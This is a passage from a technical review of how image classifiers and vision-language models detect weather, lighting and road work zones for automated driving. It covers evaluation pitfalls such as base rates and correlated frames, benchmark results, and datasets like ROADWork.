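Fog is a more extreme case. If it fills 0.2% of frames, roughly its share in BDD100K, the program that always answers "clear" is 99.8% accurate and never finds any fog. Now take a detector with 95% recall that also raises a false alarm on 2% of the fog-free frames. This table shows its results on a million frames, for three different shares of fog:

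| Share of frames with fog | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 237,500 | 15,000 | 94% | 97.3% | 75% |
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 19,960 | 9% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 99.99% |

The detector is the same in every row. The first row resembles a test on ACDC, where about a quarter of the bad-weather images show fog, and the last uses the figure for thick fog in typical North American driving that Bijelic and colleagues cite. At 0.2% only about 9% of its fog alarms are right, and its accuracy is lower than that of the program that never reports fog. The general formula is

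*precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))*

where *r* is the recall, *b* the share of frames with fog (the base rate) and *f* the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.19%.

The base rate also changes with place and time, and a system can take this into account. On a damp autumn morning in a river valley, the chance of fog is far higher than 0.2%, so a fog alarm is more likely to be correct. Sutter and colleagues improved their road-condition model by adding forecasts of temperature, humidity, wind, cloud, snow and precipitation to the camera images.

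A common remedy is to report the macro F1 score, which averages F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over all classes, so that fog counts as much as clear weather. When Rivera and colleagues tested models on their own 257 scenes, the best weather model had 76.7% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 37.5%. They caution that a low score can also occur because a class has very few examples, since one or two disputed images then change the score considerably.

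Label errors also distort scores most for rare classes. Suppose annotators correctly label all 2,000 foggy frames in a million but also mislabel 0.2% of the others as foggy. That adds 1,996 wrong labels, so only about half of the frames labelled "foggy" show fog. A perfect model would then have a measured recall of about 50%.

### Frames and events

A car driving through a fog bank gets many frames in which to detect it. If the crossing takes 20 seconds and the model checks ten frames a second, it has 200 chances. With a recall of 95% per frame, the chance of missing the fog in all 200 would be 0.05²⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

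That calculation wrongly treats each frame as an independent trial. Consecutive frames show nearly the same road in the same light, often through the same drop on the windscreen, so a network usually gives similar outputs for them. If a fog bank looks unlike the fog in the training images, the model may miss it in every frame.

Two detectors tested on 100 such fog banks can both have a per-frame recall of 95% but make different errors. One might miss ten scattered frames in every bank, so that it never misses the fog for more than a moment. The other might find every frame of 95 banks and miss the remaining five banks completely.

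False alarms can cluster in the same way. A false-alarm rate of 2% is 72 seconds per hour of clear driving. If these are isolated frames, a filter that requires frames to agree for a second will remove nearly all of them. If they form one long alarm while a low sun shines on a dirty windscreen, the filter will let it through, and the car may slow down unnecessarily.

Dependence between frames also makes test sets smaller than they look. A standard approximation for the number of independent examples is

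*n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)*

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number of frames per clip and *ρ* the correlation between errors within a clip. The rainy part of nuScenes has about 7,760 annotated frames, at about 40 per scene. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, they carry as much information as about 215 independent images.

Near-identical frames can also end up in both the training and test sets. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found that the official split of a public set of images from dirty cameras divided runs of seven or eight consecutive frames between the two. Ouattara and colleagues spaced their test frames apart, but both of their sets include frames from all 227 videos. Their best model's F1 for weather type was 0.99 on this internal test, and 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98 on three outside datasets. Different label conventions may explain part of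 the drop. Sutter and colleagues kept all images from each camera in the same set, so their accuracy of 81.5% is a better estimate for a new location.

Scoring by event would measure the share of fog banks the model detects, how long it takes to detect them and how many false alarms it raises per hour. This requires video labelled with the start and end of each condition. BDD100K has a weather label for one frame per video and nuScenes has one caption per scene, so neither has the labels needed to measure how late a model detects rain.

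### Real, simulated and edited weather

Real recordings capture the full effects of bad weather, including spray from lorries, drops on the lens and halos around headlights, so they are the best basis for estimating how often a model will fail on the road. But severe conditions are rare, their labels are open to dispute, and traffic changes with the weather. Researchers can reduce the last problem by driving the same route again in clear weather, as they did for ACDC, though the cars and pedestrians will still differ.

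Simulation can provide any amount of fog at a known density and repeat a drive exactly with only the weather changed, which makes it useful for finding the density at which a detector starts to fail. But the images are computer-generated, so a model may fail because the scene looks artificial, or succeed because simulated fog is easier than real fog, as LiDSeg's much lower scores on real foggy pictures suggest.

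Some tests edit real photographs to change the weather. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) turns 24 clear BDD100K scenes into 72 counterfactual images, copies meant to differ only in weather. It adds fog and rain with physics-based models, and snow with the image generator Stable Diffusion. As with Foggy Cityscapes, any change in a model's answer must come from the edit. The paper derives its correct answers from BDD100K's labels by fixed rules, so any errors in those labels carry over.

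An image generator may also change more than the weather. Ouattara and colleagues warn that style-transfer programs, which repaint a picture in another style, can in principle replace one traffic sign with another, because both belong to the same class of object. Testers therefore have to check edited images for altered signs, signals and lane markings before using them.

Tests on synthetic and real weather can give very different results for the same detector. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, synthetic snow lowered the F1 score for detecting people from 0.86 to 0.66 for YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector. On BDD100K's real daytime images, overcast skies, rain and snow changed the model's detection of vehicles by about as much as random variation between two sets of similar images. Night changed it about four to five times as much. The two tests used different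 objects and image sources, so they do not isolate the effect of synthetic snow. BDD100K's "snowy" label also covers streets where snow is only lying on the ground, which may be much easier for a detector than a snowstorm.

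## How well models name the weather and the light

A developer can get a weather label for each camera image by training a classifier on labelled images or by asking a general VLM that has had no such training. VLMs' published scores on this task range from below 50% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the conditions and questions tested, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

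### Two ways to get a label

A classifier such as ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, computes a score *sₖ* for each label *k* on a fixed list. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

*pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

Training adjusts the network so that the human label gets a higher probability, which also teaches it the annotators' habits.

Some VLMs use the same formula but get the scores by comparing the image with written descriptions, such as "a road in the rain". CLIP, which many later VLMs use to process images, turns the image into a long list of numbers (a vector) and does the same with each description. The score is the similarity of the two vectors multiplied by a constant of about 100. If the similarity is 0.27 for rain, 0.25 for an overcast sky and 0.22 for fog, the scores are 27, 25 and 22, and the probabilities are 88%, 12% and less than 1%. Small differences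 in similarity can therefore produce a confident answer, and rewording a description may be enough to change it. The probabilities cover only the descriptions on the list, so if none of them mentions fog, a foggy image will get some other label.

Other VLMs answer questions. LLaVA, an open model, passes CLIP's image features to a language model, which writes the answer word by word.

Rivera and colleagues compared the two approaches on BDD100K. Two ResNets trained on that dataset labelled the weather correctly in 77.1% of images. The most accurate VLM, with no such training, reached 75.1%. It was a version of LLaVA with 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On macro F1, the best VLM, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, scored 71.8%, compared with 66.0% for the better ResNet. The ResNets' small lead in accuracy may only reflect their training on BDD100K's labelling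 conventions. They also need far less computing power than the LLaVA model, which took about 1.5 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

### What ContextVLM's 95% averages over

Sural and colleagues report a headline accuracy of more than 95% for ContextVLM, which asks a VLM one yes-or-no question for each of 24 driving conditions. They measured it on DrivingContexts, a dataset they built in two parts. They labelled by hand 1,467 images from two public driving datasets, their own drives in Pittsburgh and the web. Another 66,647 images came from their car's front camera on drives in Pennsylvania, many of them at night or in fog or rain. With 24 questions per image, the dataset has about 1.6 million image-question pairs.

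People could not label so many pairs, so VLMs labelled the second part. A condition went into the labels only if every VLM reported it with more than 90% confidence, and people then checked a sample. Machines supplied about 98% of all the labels. The paper describes only two VLMs, the same two that it tests, so they probably helped produce the labels they were tested against. If so, faint drizzle that one of them missed would not have been labelled as rain.

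The first of the two is ViLT, a small model with 87 million parameters that processes words and pieces of the image together, and the second is a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Tested zero-shot on the hand-labelled images, ViLT answered 93.0% of questions correctly and LLaVA 90.7%. ViLT was also about 45 times faster per question. The figure above 95% came only after the researchers trained ViLT further on up to 256 labelled examples, a method known as few-shot learning. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. If neighbouring frames from one drive were in both sets, the test was easier than one on new roads would be.

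The 95% is an average over all 24 questions, including whether the car is outdoors and whether the road is paved. The precision and recall in the zero-shot test imply that only about 26% of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 74%. The average also counts each question separately, while a car needs the whole list to be correct. At 95% accuracy, an average of 1.2 of the 24 answers are wrong per image. If errors were independent, only 29% of images would have all 24 answers correct. Errors probably cluster in difficult images, which would make the true share higher.

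Sural and colleagues also ran ContextVLM, with ViLT, on 4,000 frames from two public collections of bad-weather video. This table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Question | Sunny day | Snowy day | Rain, by day and at dusk | Rain and snow at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it daytime? | 100 | 99.8 | 41.3 | 100 |
| Is it night? | 100 | 99.8 | 62.6 | 100 |
| Is it sunny? | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
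| Is it rainy? | 100 | 75.6 | 92.2 | 69.1 |
| Is it snowy? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.4 |

The 20 figures average 91%, close to the headline result, but the model was right about daytime in only 41% of the rainy day-and-dusk frames, and it reported rain in about a quarter of the snowy daytime frames. Each column is based on 1,000 video frames, which may come from only a few drives, so the 41% could be largely due to one gloomy afternoon. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about when day ends, since ContextVLM has a separate question for twilight.

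### One model, two very different scores

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLADBench, a test of about 12,000 driving questions, including 248 on weather and 200 on light. The researchers picked scenes by hand from 12 public datasets and avoided ones that were too easy to recognise. For most questions, the model chooses from a list of 4 to 10 answers.

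A VLADBench score isn't a plain accuracy. For these questions, 20% of it depends on whether the model answers in the required format and 80% on whether the answer is right. A model that always keeps to the format gets 20 points before it has recognised anything, and a score of 70 then means an accuracy of 62.5%. This table compares smaller and larger versions of five model families, with sizes in billions of parameters:

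| Model family | Sizes | Light, smaller | Light, larger | Weather, smaller | Weather, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 8 and 76 | 66.3 | 70.4 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 and 72 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 and 72 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | 7 and 72 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |

Models with roughly ten times as many parameters scored only 1.3 points higher on light and 1.7 higher on weather, on average. With so few questions, chance alone could shift a score by 2 or 3 points. Two commercial models did no better overall. GPT-4o scored 67.2 on light and 69.3 on weather, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56.4 and 73.2.

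The labels may explain why size helped so little. Li, Tian and colleagues list overcast, clear, rainy, cloudy and snowy as the weather conditions, and their labels for light include "low", "very low" and "dark". A larger model may be no better than a smaller one at predicting whether an annotator would call a grey sky "cloudy" or "overcast". Training can teach a model how annotators use these labels. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter InternVL2 on 2.7 million questions, about half of them on driving, its weather score rose from 69.7 to 74.2, almost the same as the 76-billion version's. Narrower training didn't have this effect. A 4-billion model trained on a single set of driving questions, DriveLM, scored 65.2.

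*Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) reports a much higher score on NuPlanQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about recorded drives. LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters answered 89.4% of the weather and lighting questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and the model did hardly better than that without the images. The same model scored 68.7 for weather in the VLADBench table, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% if it always kept to the answer format.

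The gap of nearly 30 points must therefore come from the tests. NuPlanQA offers four answers per question, while VLADBench offers up to ten and targets difficult scenes with similar wrong answers. The 89.4% figure also combines weather with light and isn't broken down by condition, so it doesn't show how well the model recognises drizzle or dusk.

### Easy snow, difficult rain

In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2025) collected 160 short clips from roadside cameras in Georgia, Virginia and California and asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL whether the weather in each was clear, rainy or snowy. With a simple question, the model recognised all 21 snowy clips and 92% of the 66 clear ones, but only 73% of the rainy ones, some of which it called clear.

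Snow on the ground changes large parts of an image and stays there, while light rain may show only as faint streaks, a slight gloss on the road or spray behind a lorry. The clips lasted 4 to 7 seconds and many were poor quality, so these signs were easy to miss. Mistaking rain for clear weather is also the more dangerous error, because the car may then not allow for a longer braking distance.

The perfect score for snow comes from only 21 clips, and a model that recognised just 87% of snowy scenes would still have a 5% chance of getting them all right. The score may also reflect how well the model recognises snow on the ground more than falling snow. In the ContextVLM test, accuracy on the snow question was 100% on the snowy day but 76% in mixed rain and snow at night, when little is visible beyond the reach of the headlights.

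Dusk also seems difficult. On Rivera and colleagues' German scenes, the best model for time of day, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, was 90.7% accurate but had a macro F1 of only 54.1%. The gap suggests that it did badly on rarer labels such as twilight, though the hardest labels had fewer than ten scenes each. Glare was easier, and the best model for it was 88.7% accurate with a macro F1 of 81.6%. Some of that model's errors were false alarms on bright images where the important details were still visible.

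There is little direct evidence on how well models recognise thin fog. VLADBench and the highway study have no fog label, and Sural and colleagues did not ask about fog in their bad-weather videos. They scored ContextVLM on fog in their hand-labelled images, but those labels only record whether an image is foggy, so the result doesn't separate thin fog from thick. The optical model of fog suggests that thin fog should be hard to recognise. At a visibility of 600 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 78% of its contrast, so only the distant part of the picture looks noticeably different, and buildings often hide that part in a city.

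Fog and rain can also look alike, especially at night, when drops on the windscreen and reflections from a wet road can create a similar haze. In one of Sural and colleagues' examples, ContextVLM reported both rain and fog in an image that the researchers describe only as night driving in rain. They don't say whether "foggy" was a mistake, and one example cannot show how often models confuse the two.

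### When the weather changes

Most tests use images with a single, settled condition. Kondapally, Kumar and Mohan (2026), in *Eyes on the Road, Words in the Changing Skies*, studied transitions between conditions, such as a cloudy sky turning to rain or fog giving way to sun. They argue that existing datasets contain too few of these transitions and that current VLMs handle them poorly. Their dataset covers 16 transitional states, using images from a generative model and captions, questions and answers written by hand. They also built a small VLM for these conditions.

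They scored it with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a reference text. These scores are a poor measure of whether the model got the weather right. If the reference is "it is raining and the road is wet" and the model writes "it is snowing and the road is wet", seven of the eight words match. Li, Tian and colleagues rejected these measures for VLADBench because sentences with opposite meanings can receive similar scores. The generated images add further uncertainty because real transitions may look different.

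Tunnels produce the most abrupt changes in light. Just before the exit, most of the image is dark and the opening may be so bright that the camera records it as plain white, which hides the weather outside. In one example from inside a tunnel, Rivera and colleagues had labelled the weather "undefined", but most models called it clear, probably because of sunlight shining in from behind. "Unknown" would be a safer answer for a car, since it could be raining at the other end.

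Smoothing the labels over time can make the delay longer. If a car uses the most common label from the last three seconds, a new condition takes about 1.5 seconds to become the most common label, even if the model recognises it immediately. At 108 km/h, the car travels 45 metres in that time.

### Whether step-by-step prompts help

A common way to improve a VLM's answers is to have it reason in steps before it decides. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts written by a larger model, GPT-4o. For weather, they prompted Qwen2.5-VL to examine the sky, any falling rain or snow, the ground and the behaviour of vehicles, and then choose a label.

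This made almost no difference to weather recognition. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.5% on clear clips, which is two more clips out of 66, and stayed at 100% on snow. On rain it fell from 73.2% to 71.2%, but the model may have recognised the same number of rainy clips both times, because those figures match 52 correct answers out of 71 and 52 out of 73.

The effect was much larger when the question was how wet the road was. These are the percentages of correct answers from video alone:

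| State of the road | Clips | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 66 | 83 | 95 |
| Rain, partly wet | 51 | 37 | 59 |
| Rain, fully wet | 73 | 23 | 57 |
| Rain, flooded | 18 | 0 | 58 |
| Snow, partly wet | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Snow, fully wet | 9 | 56 | 0 |
| Snow, risk of ice | 21 | 76 | 14 |

Across all 243 clips, the share of correct answers rose from about 47% to 63%. But for the risk of ice, arguably the condition a driver most needs to know about, the number of correct answers fell from 16 out of 21 to 3. The step-by-step prompt reached 100% on ice only when the researchers gave the model weather data such as temperature and humidity. The simple prompt got 14% with the same data.

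These gains don't show that reasoning improves perception, because the long prompt for rain also defined the categories and told the model to choose "flooded" over "fully wet" when in doubt. That rule raises recall for flooded roads even if the model is no better at recognising them, and it will mislabel some wet roads as flooded. A developer could get part of the benefit by writing clearer definitions.

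Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes*. They built AD²-Bench from about 10,000 images of difficult street scenes, many in bad weather or darkness. A step-by-step prompt raised the overall score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL slightly, from 55.0% to 57.5%. The average length of its answers grew from 120 to 345 tokens, which in a car would delay each answer. The model's confidence in its wording also fell, and fell further in bad weather than in clear weather.

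### Larger and newer models

The results by condition come from small or fairly old models: ViLT (87 million parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) and LLaVA (13 billion). VLADBench includes models of up to 76 billion parameters, but they date from 2025 or earlier. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so their results do not establish how well those models recognise drizzle or dusk.

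The newest model in the group is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Wei and colleagues tested on AD²-Bench. It scored 61.4% overall, compared with 55.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gained about ten points on questions that require reasoning about events. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 55.0% at 7 billion parameters to 60.7% at 72 billion, so size helped more here than on VLADBench's weather questions. But AD²-Bench mostly tests whether a model can find objects, read signs and work out what is happening in bad conditions, so a model's overall score could rise without it getting any better at telling rain from a clear sky.

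Wei and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to mark the relevant part of the image before describing it. It scored 67.7%, higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash and all the larger models in their comparison. Specialised training can therefore matter more than size, which helps in cars, where computers have to answer quickly. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA took 27 seconds to answer all 24 of ContextVLM's questions on a laptop graphics card, even when it received them together. ViLT, by contrast, needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

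## How models recognise roadworks

Rain and darkness change most of an image, but a work zone may appear only as a few small objects whose meaning depends on where they stand. Twenty cones stacked on the back of a parked lorry leave every lane open, but setting out ten of them in a slanting line from the kerb to the lane marking closes a lane. An object detector could report almost the same thing in both cases, a lorry and a lot of cones.

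### What a work zone consists of

Ghosh and colleagues, who built the ROADWork dataset, define a work zone as activity on the road that "redefines the road network and traffic rules". In the US its layout follows the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the federal standard for signs and markings. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. Signs announce the closure, and then a taper, a slanting line of cones, drums or panels, moves traffic sideways. Barriers or more cones separate the open lane from the closed work space. An arrow board may show which way to pass. A small site might have only a van and four cones, and crews rearrange larger sites as the work progresses.

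Software can test for an arrangement as well as for objects. Liu and colleagues sorted their test scenes using a rule that identified a taper wherever at least four cones or similar devices on one side formed a line at an angle to the car's direction of travel. Cones stacked on a lorry would normally fail that test. Ghosh and colleagues used a simpler rule to search for photographs of roadworks. An image had to contain at least three work-zone objects of two different types, covering at least 10% of its area. A nearby works lorry loaded with cones could meet this rule, but ten cones closing a lane 50 metres ahead would not, because they would cover only about 0.2% of an image with a 50-degree view. The rule works for collecting pictures, but a car that used it would recognise many closures too late.

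Work zones also contradict other information the car has. The old lane markings often remain on the road and lead straight into the cones. In Germany, temporary markings are yellow and override the white ones, whereas in the US a yellow line normally separates opposing traffic. A model trained in one country may therefore detect a yellow line in the other but misinterpret it.

The stored map causes a similar conflict. Many automated cars carry a detailed map of lanes, speed limits and junctions, which describes the road as it was at the last survey. If the map marks a lane as open and the camera shows cones across it, the car needs a rule for which to follow. The cones override the map's lanes just as they override painted ones, although the car can still use the map's kerbs and buildings to work out its position. If the car follows the cones when the map is right, it only makes an unnecessary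 lane change. Wrongly following the map is more dangerous because it takes the car into the work space, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis in the cases behind the company's June 2026 safety recall.

### What ROADWork contains

The 2025 edition of ROADWork has grown to 9,650 images. It also has 4,375 30-second videos and covers about 5,000 work zones. Ghosh and colleagues took 2,338 of the images themselves in Pittsburgh. They picked another 5,078 by hand from 45 million frames of road-inspection video shot in other US cities. Their trained models found most of the rest in other collections. According to *Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), only 19 of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes are drives through work zones, even though its makers looked for construction sites.

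The annotators outlined 15 types of object and labelled 8,242 temporary signs, which carry 62 kinds of graphic and 360 different texts. They also recorded whether each arrow board pointed left, pointed right or was off. Reading a sign correctly is not enough to determine whether a car should obey it, because some signs are meant only for pedestrians or delivery drivers. One kind is a notice that a particular restaurant is closed during construction, which matters only to a car heading there.

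The dataset also records a path through the work zone. Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed the camera's movement from each video, using Google Street View images with known positions as reference points. They then projected the driven path onto the road surface and back into the frames. This produced paths for 129,017 frames from 1,936 sequences. Each path has 20 evenly spaced points, and a model has to predict the last 15 from the first five.

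These paths show where one driver went, but other routes may also have been safe. The paths in the prediction task have no timestamps, so a model can score well without predicting when to slow down or wait.

### Results before and after training

Ghosh and colleagues compared general-purpose models with models trained on ROADWork. In the table, AP is average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. It is stricter than the mAP50 used earlier because it also averages in scores that require predicted boxes or outlines to fit more closely.

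| Task | Measure | General-purpose model | With ROADWork training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find work-zone images in BDD100K | Images found (precision) | Detic: 32 (52%) | Mask R-CNN: 411 (85%) |
| Draw boxes around objects | AP | Grounding DINO: 6.6 | Grounding DINO: 37.9 |
| Outline objects | AP | Detic: 4.2 | Mask DINO: 39.0 |
| Outline signs and tell their types apart | AP | Detic: 1.1 | Mask DINO: 32.8 |
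| Read words on signs | Words correct, % | GPT-4o: 11.9 | Glass, with a trained sign detector: 59.6 |
| Describe the scene | SPICE | LLaVA-1.5: 9.9 | LLaVA-1.5: 42.7 |
| Predict the end of the path | Within 0.5°, % | YNet, ordinary street classes: 43.7 | YNet, work-zone classes: 53.6 |

Detic and Grounding DINO are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object names a user types in. Both did very badly on work-zone objects, many of which are probably rare in their training images. Grounding DINO provides the clearest evidence that further training helps, because the same network was tested before and after. Its AP rose by 31 points on ROADWork and barely changed on ordinary street scenes (34.2 before and 34.4 after on Cityscapes).

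The first row has no recall figure because nobody has counted all the roadworks in BDD100K. The trained network found nearly 13 times as many as Detic, but it may still have missed many.

Gemini 2.5 Flash read 4.5% of the words on work-zone signs correctly, and GPT-4o read 11.9%. Gemini found 94% of the characters on the signs, but only 15% of the characters it produced were correct, perhaps because it also transcribed other text in the scene. Glass, a network specialised in reading text in photographs, got 56% of words right without any work-zone training. Ghosh and colleagues raised this to 59.6% by using their trained detector to find each sign, then enlarging that part of the image and passing it to Glass.

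The benefit was greater for signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, where the same method raised word accuracy from 13% to 32%. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image with a 50-degree view, a sign 1.2 metres wide spans 32 pixels at about 77 metres, which a car at 108 km/h covers in 2.6 seconds. The system still misreads about two words in three beyond that distance, where a warning such as "right lane closed" would be most useful.

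The gain in scene description is harder to interpret. SPICE compares the objects, properties and relations in a model's description with those in a human one. A single annotator wrote all the human descriptions with a standard vocabulary, so part of the gain may come from learning that vocabulary. The trained LLaVA also described objects that were not there. Giving it a list of detected objects reduced these errors and raised its SPICE score to 46.6, and giving it a list of the objects actually present raised the score to 49.9. This suggests that better detection would improve the descriptions slightly, but that much of the remaining error has another cause.

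The last row compares two versions of YNet, a network for predicting paths, both trained on ROADWork's paths. They differed only in whether the segmentation network supplying YNet's input could recognise work-zone objects. A sideways error of half a degree is about 44 centimetres at 50 metres. On strongly curved paths, where following the old lane is least likely to work, the better version placed only 38% of end points within half a degree.

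Location also affects the results. When Ghosh and colleagues added the other cities to the training data of a detector trained on Pittsburgh alone, its AP across all cities rose by 7.4 points. Methods for adapting a detector with unlabelled images of the new cities hardly helped, and for vertical panels they fell about 21 points short of training with labels. Mask DINO scored 38.0 on an extra set of Pittsburgh images that included rain, fog, snow and night, but 30.1 on images from rural roads. The extra Pittsburgh set has 157 images, so its score is weak evidence that bad weather does little harm. The rural result suggests that training on city images transfers imperfectly to other roads.

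### Asking VLMs for a way through

A vision-language model (VLM) that identifies traffic cones may still plan a path through them. In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six VLM-based planners, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, on ROADWork. They counted a prediction as a failure if it was on average more than 50 pixels from the human path and ended more than 100 pixels away. At a distance of 50 metres, 100 pixels is about 2.4 metres, more than half a lane. By this measure, the planners failed on most predictions in 70% to 82% of scenarios.

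Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, tested newer models and then trained one. Each model received three consecutive frames and the first five points of the path. Errors are in pixels, and a collision means that the predicted path intersected an obstacle in the image:

| Model | Average error | Error at the end | Collisions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 16.1 | 47.2 | 17.4 |
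| Gemini 3 Pro, zero-shot | 19.4 | 58.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters, zero-shot | 19.3 | 49.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters, zero-shot | 18.1 | 49.8 | 19.0 |
| The same 8-billion model, trained on paths | 12.1 | 42.3 | 14.7 |
| The same, also trained to explain its manoeuvre and match its path to it | 10.7 | 35.9 | 7.0 |

To produce the explanations, vision models listed the objects near the driven path, and GPT-5.2 used that list to write a short reason for the driver's manoeuvre. In a final round of training, the 8-billion-parameter model received a reward when its stated manoeuvre, such as "steer left", matched the shape of its predicted path. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from ordinary training on paths, but the explanations and the reward accounted for most of the drop in collisions.

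Jiang and colleagues conclude that VLMs can see work-zone objects but lack the knowledge to connect them to a manoeuvre. The models' scores do not fully establish this, because a zero-shot model has to express its plan as pixel coordinates. That is an unusual task, so a model that understood the closure could still draw a poor path. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are also no longer among the strongest models.

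Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to report the state of the lanes and which side the work zone was on before it predicted a path. When the model named a side, that side matched the human description 93% of the time. They also tested two other trained planners, LightEMMA and OpenEMMA, with the human description of the scene included in the prompt. About 5% of these planners' paths still hit an object, went too far into the work space or crossed a line of cones, so an accurate description did not guarantee a usable path.

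SAGE therefore uses the VLM only to help rank possible paths. Other networks generate 120 paths from the road surface and the positions of the devices, and a separate program ranks them. The VLM's own path has a weight of 30% in the ranking. Finally, a set of rules based on the MUTCD checks whether the chosen path enters the work space, crosses a line of cones or ends on the side of the works. If it does, SAGE looks for a similar path that passes the check.

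With the VLM and the rule check, violations fell from 2.7% to 1.7% of paths. Violations were more common in the 137 scenes where continuing as before would have caused one, and there the rate fell from 34% to 24%. The VLM is slow. It took 0.7 seconds to describe the closure and 3.1 seconds to finish its path, and a car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds. SAGE can use the geometric ranking alone until the VLM's answer arrives.

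The same experiments show a weakness in the path test. According to Liu and colleagues, the five points given to the model are the start of the route the human drove after the picture was taken. They show the initial direction, and a real car would not have them. A program that ignored the image and continued those points at a constant speed and heading had an average error of 21.5 pixels, compared with 25.8 for a general-purpose VLM, the zero-shot Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The error figures also cannot be compared across papers. Liao and colleagues report an end-point error of 286 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL, while Liu and colleagues report 65 for their version.

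There is much less evidence on flaggers, the workers who direct traffic by hand or with a STOP/SLOW sign. SAGE leaves them out because its paths contain no timing. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) presents pilot datasets of gestures that instruct a vehicle, but these are not specific to roadworks. A proper test would need video to show when the signal changes. It would also need night scenes, because some braking systems responded badly to reflective strips.

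### A roadwork detector tested in Berlin

Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, took a different approach, with a small detection network and explicit rules for grouping objects into a site. They developed the system at Freie Universität Berlin, in a project funded by the German transport ministry. It works in six steps:

1. A front camera supplies images, six low-resolution lidar sensors supply the outlines of obstacles, and the car reports its speed.
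2. YOLO11m, a fast object detector, looks for barriers, cones and two kinds of vertical panel, one telling drivers to pass on the left and the other on the right.
3. The software projects the lidar outlines into the image and matches them to the detector's boxes, which gives each object a position on the road. The lidar scans too low to measure height, so the software assumes that every object is 1.6 metres tall.
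4. An object counts only after repeated detections. The system requires five at 50 km/h but only two at 100 km/h, because a faster car has fewer frames in which to see it.
5. Objects close enough together become one site. Panels may be up to 12 metres apart, since German roadworks typically place them every 10 metres, while barriers may be only 2 metres apart.
6. Once the car has travelled 50 metres without another roadwork object, the system closes the site and saves its outline in map coordinates.

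In the third step, the system rejects a match when the lidar outline is more than twice as large as the box around a cone or panel. The researchers added this rule to stop objects from merging with walls, but it would probably also exclude misleading cones on a parked lorry, because the lidar would outline the whole lorry.

Wullrich and colleagues trained the network first on about 4,200 relabelled ROADWork images and then on 2,000 images taken in Berlin. An early version raised too many false alarms, so they ran it on some 20 hours of recorded driving and checked its detections by hand. They then added more than 3,200 of the frames that had caused false alarms to the training data as examples without roadworks. Increasing the share of such images from 10% to 60% cut false alarms by more than 80% and missed objects by 25%.

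Confidence thresholds were also set high to limit false alarms. Precision was about 99% or higher for every class, but recall fell to 76% for barriers and 75% for "pass left" panels. Many of the missed objects were far away, and the car would have more chances to detect them as it approached.

For the final test, the researchers replayed sensor recordings from drives past 11 Berlin construction sites that the network had not trained on. They measured the true positions with a much more detailed lidar. Over nearly 100 measurements, the system's position estimates were off by 0.32 metres on average. It produced about 11 results per second on a laptop, fast enough to use while driving.

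The network detected the relevant objects at all 11 sites, but this is a small sample. A system that finds only 76% of sites would still have a 5% chance of finding all 11. The test also measured positions, and the car did not have to steer around anything. The lidar detected cones only at very short range. The system sometimes joined panels on opposite sides of a bend into one site, and it could not measure the far end of a site when other objects blocked the view.

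### Signs and cones in other countries

The available datasets cover few countries in any detail:

| Dataset | Location | Work-zone labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROADWork | 18 US cities, plus some images from around the world | 15 object types, sign text, descriptions, paths |
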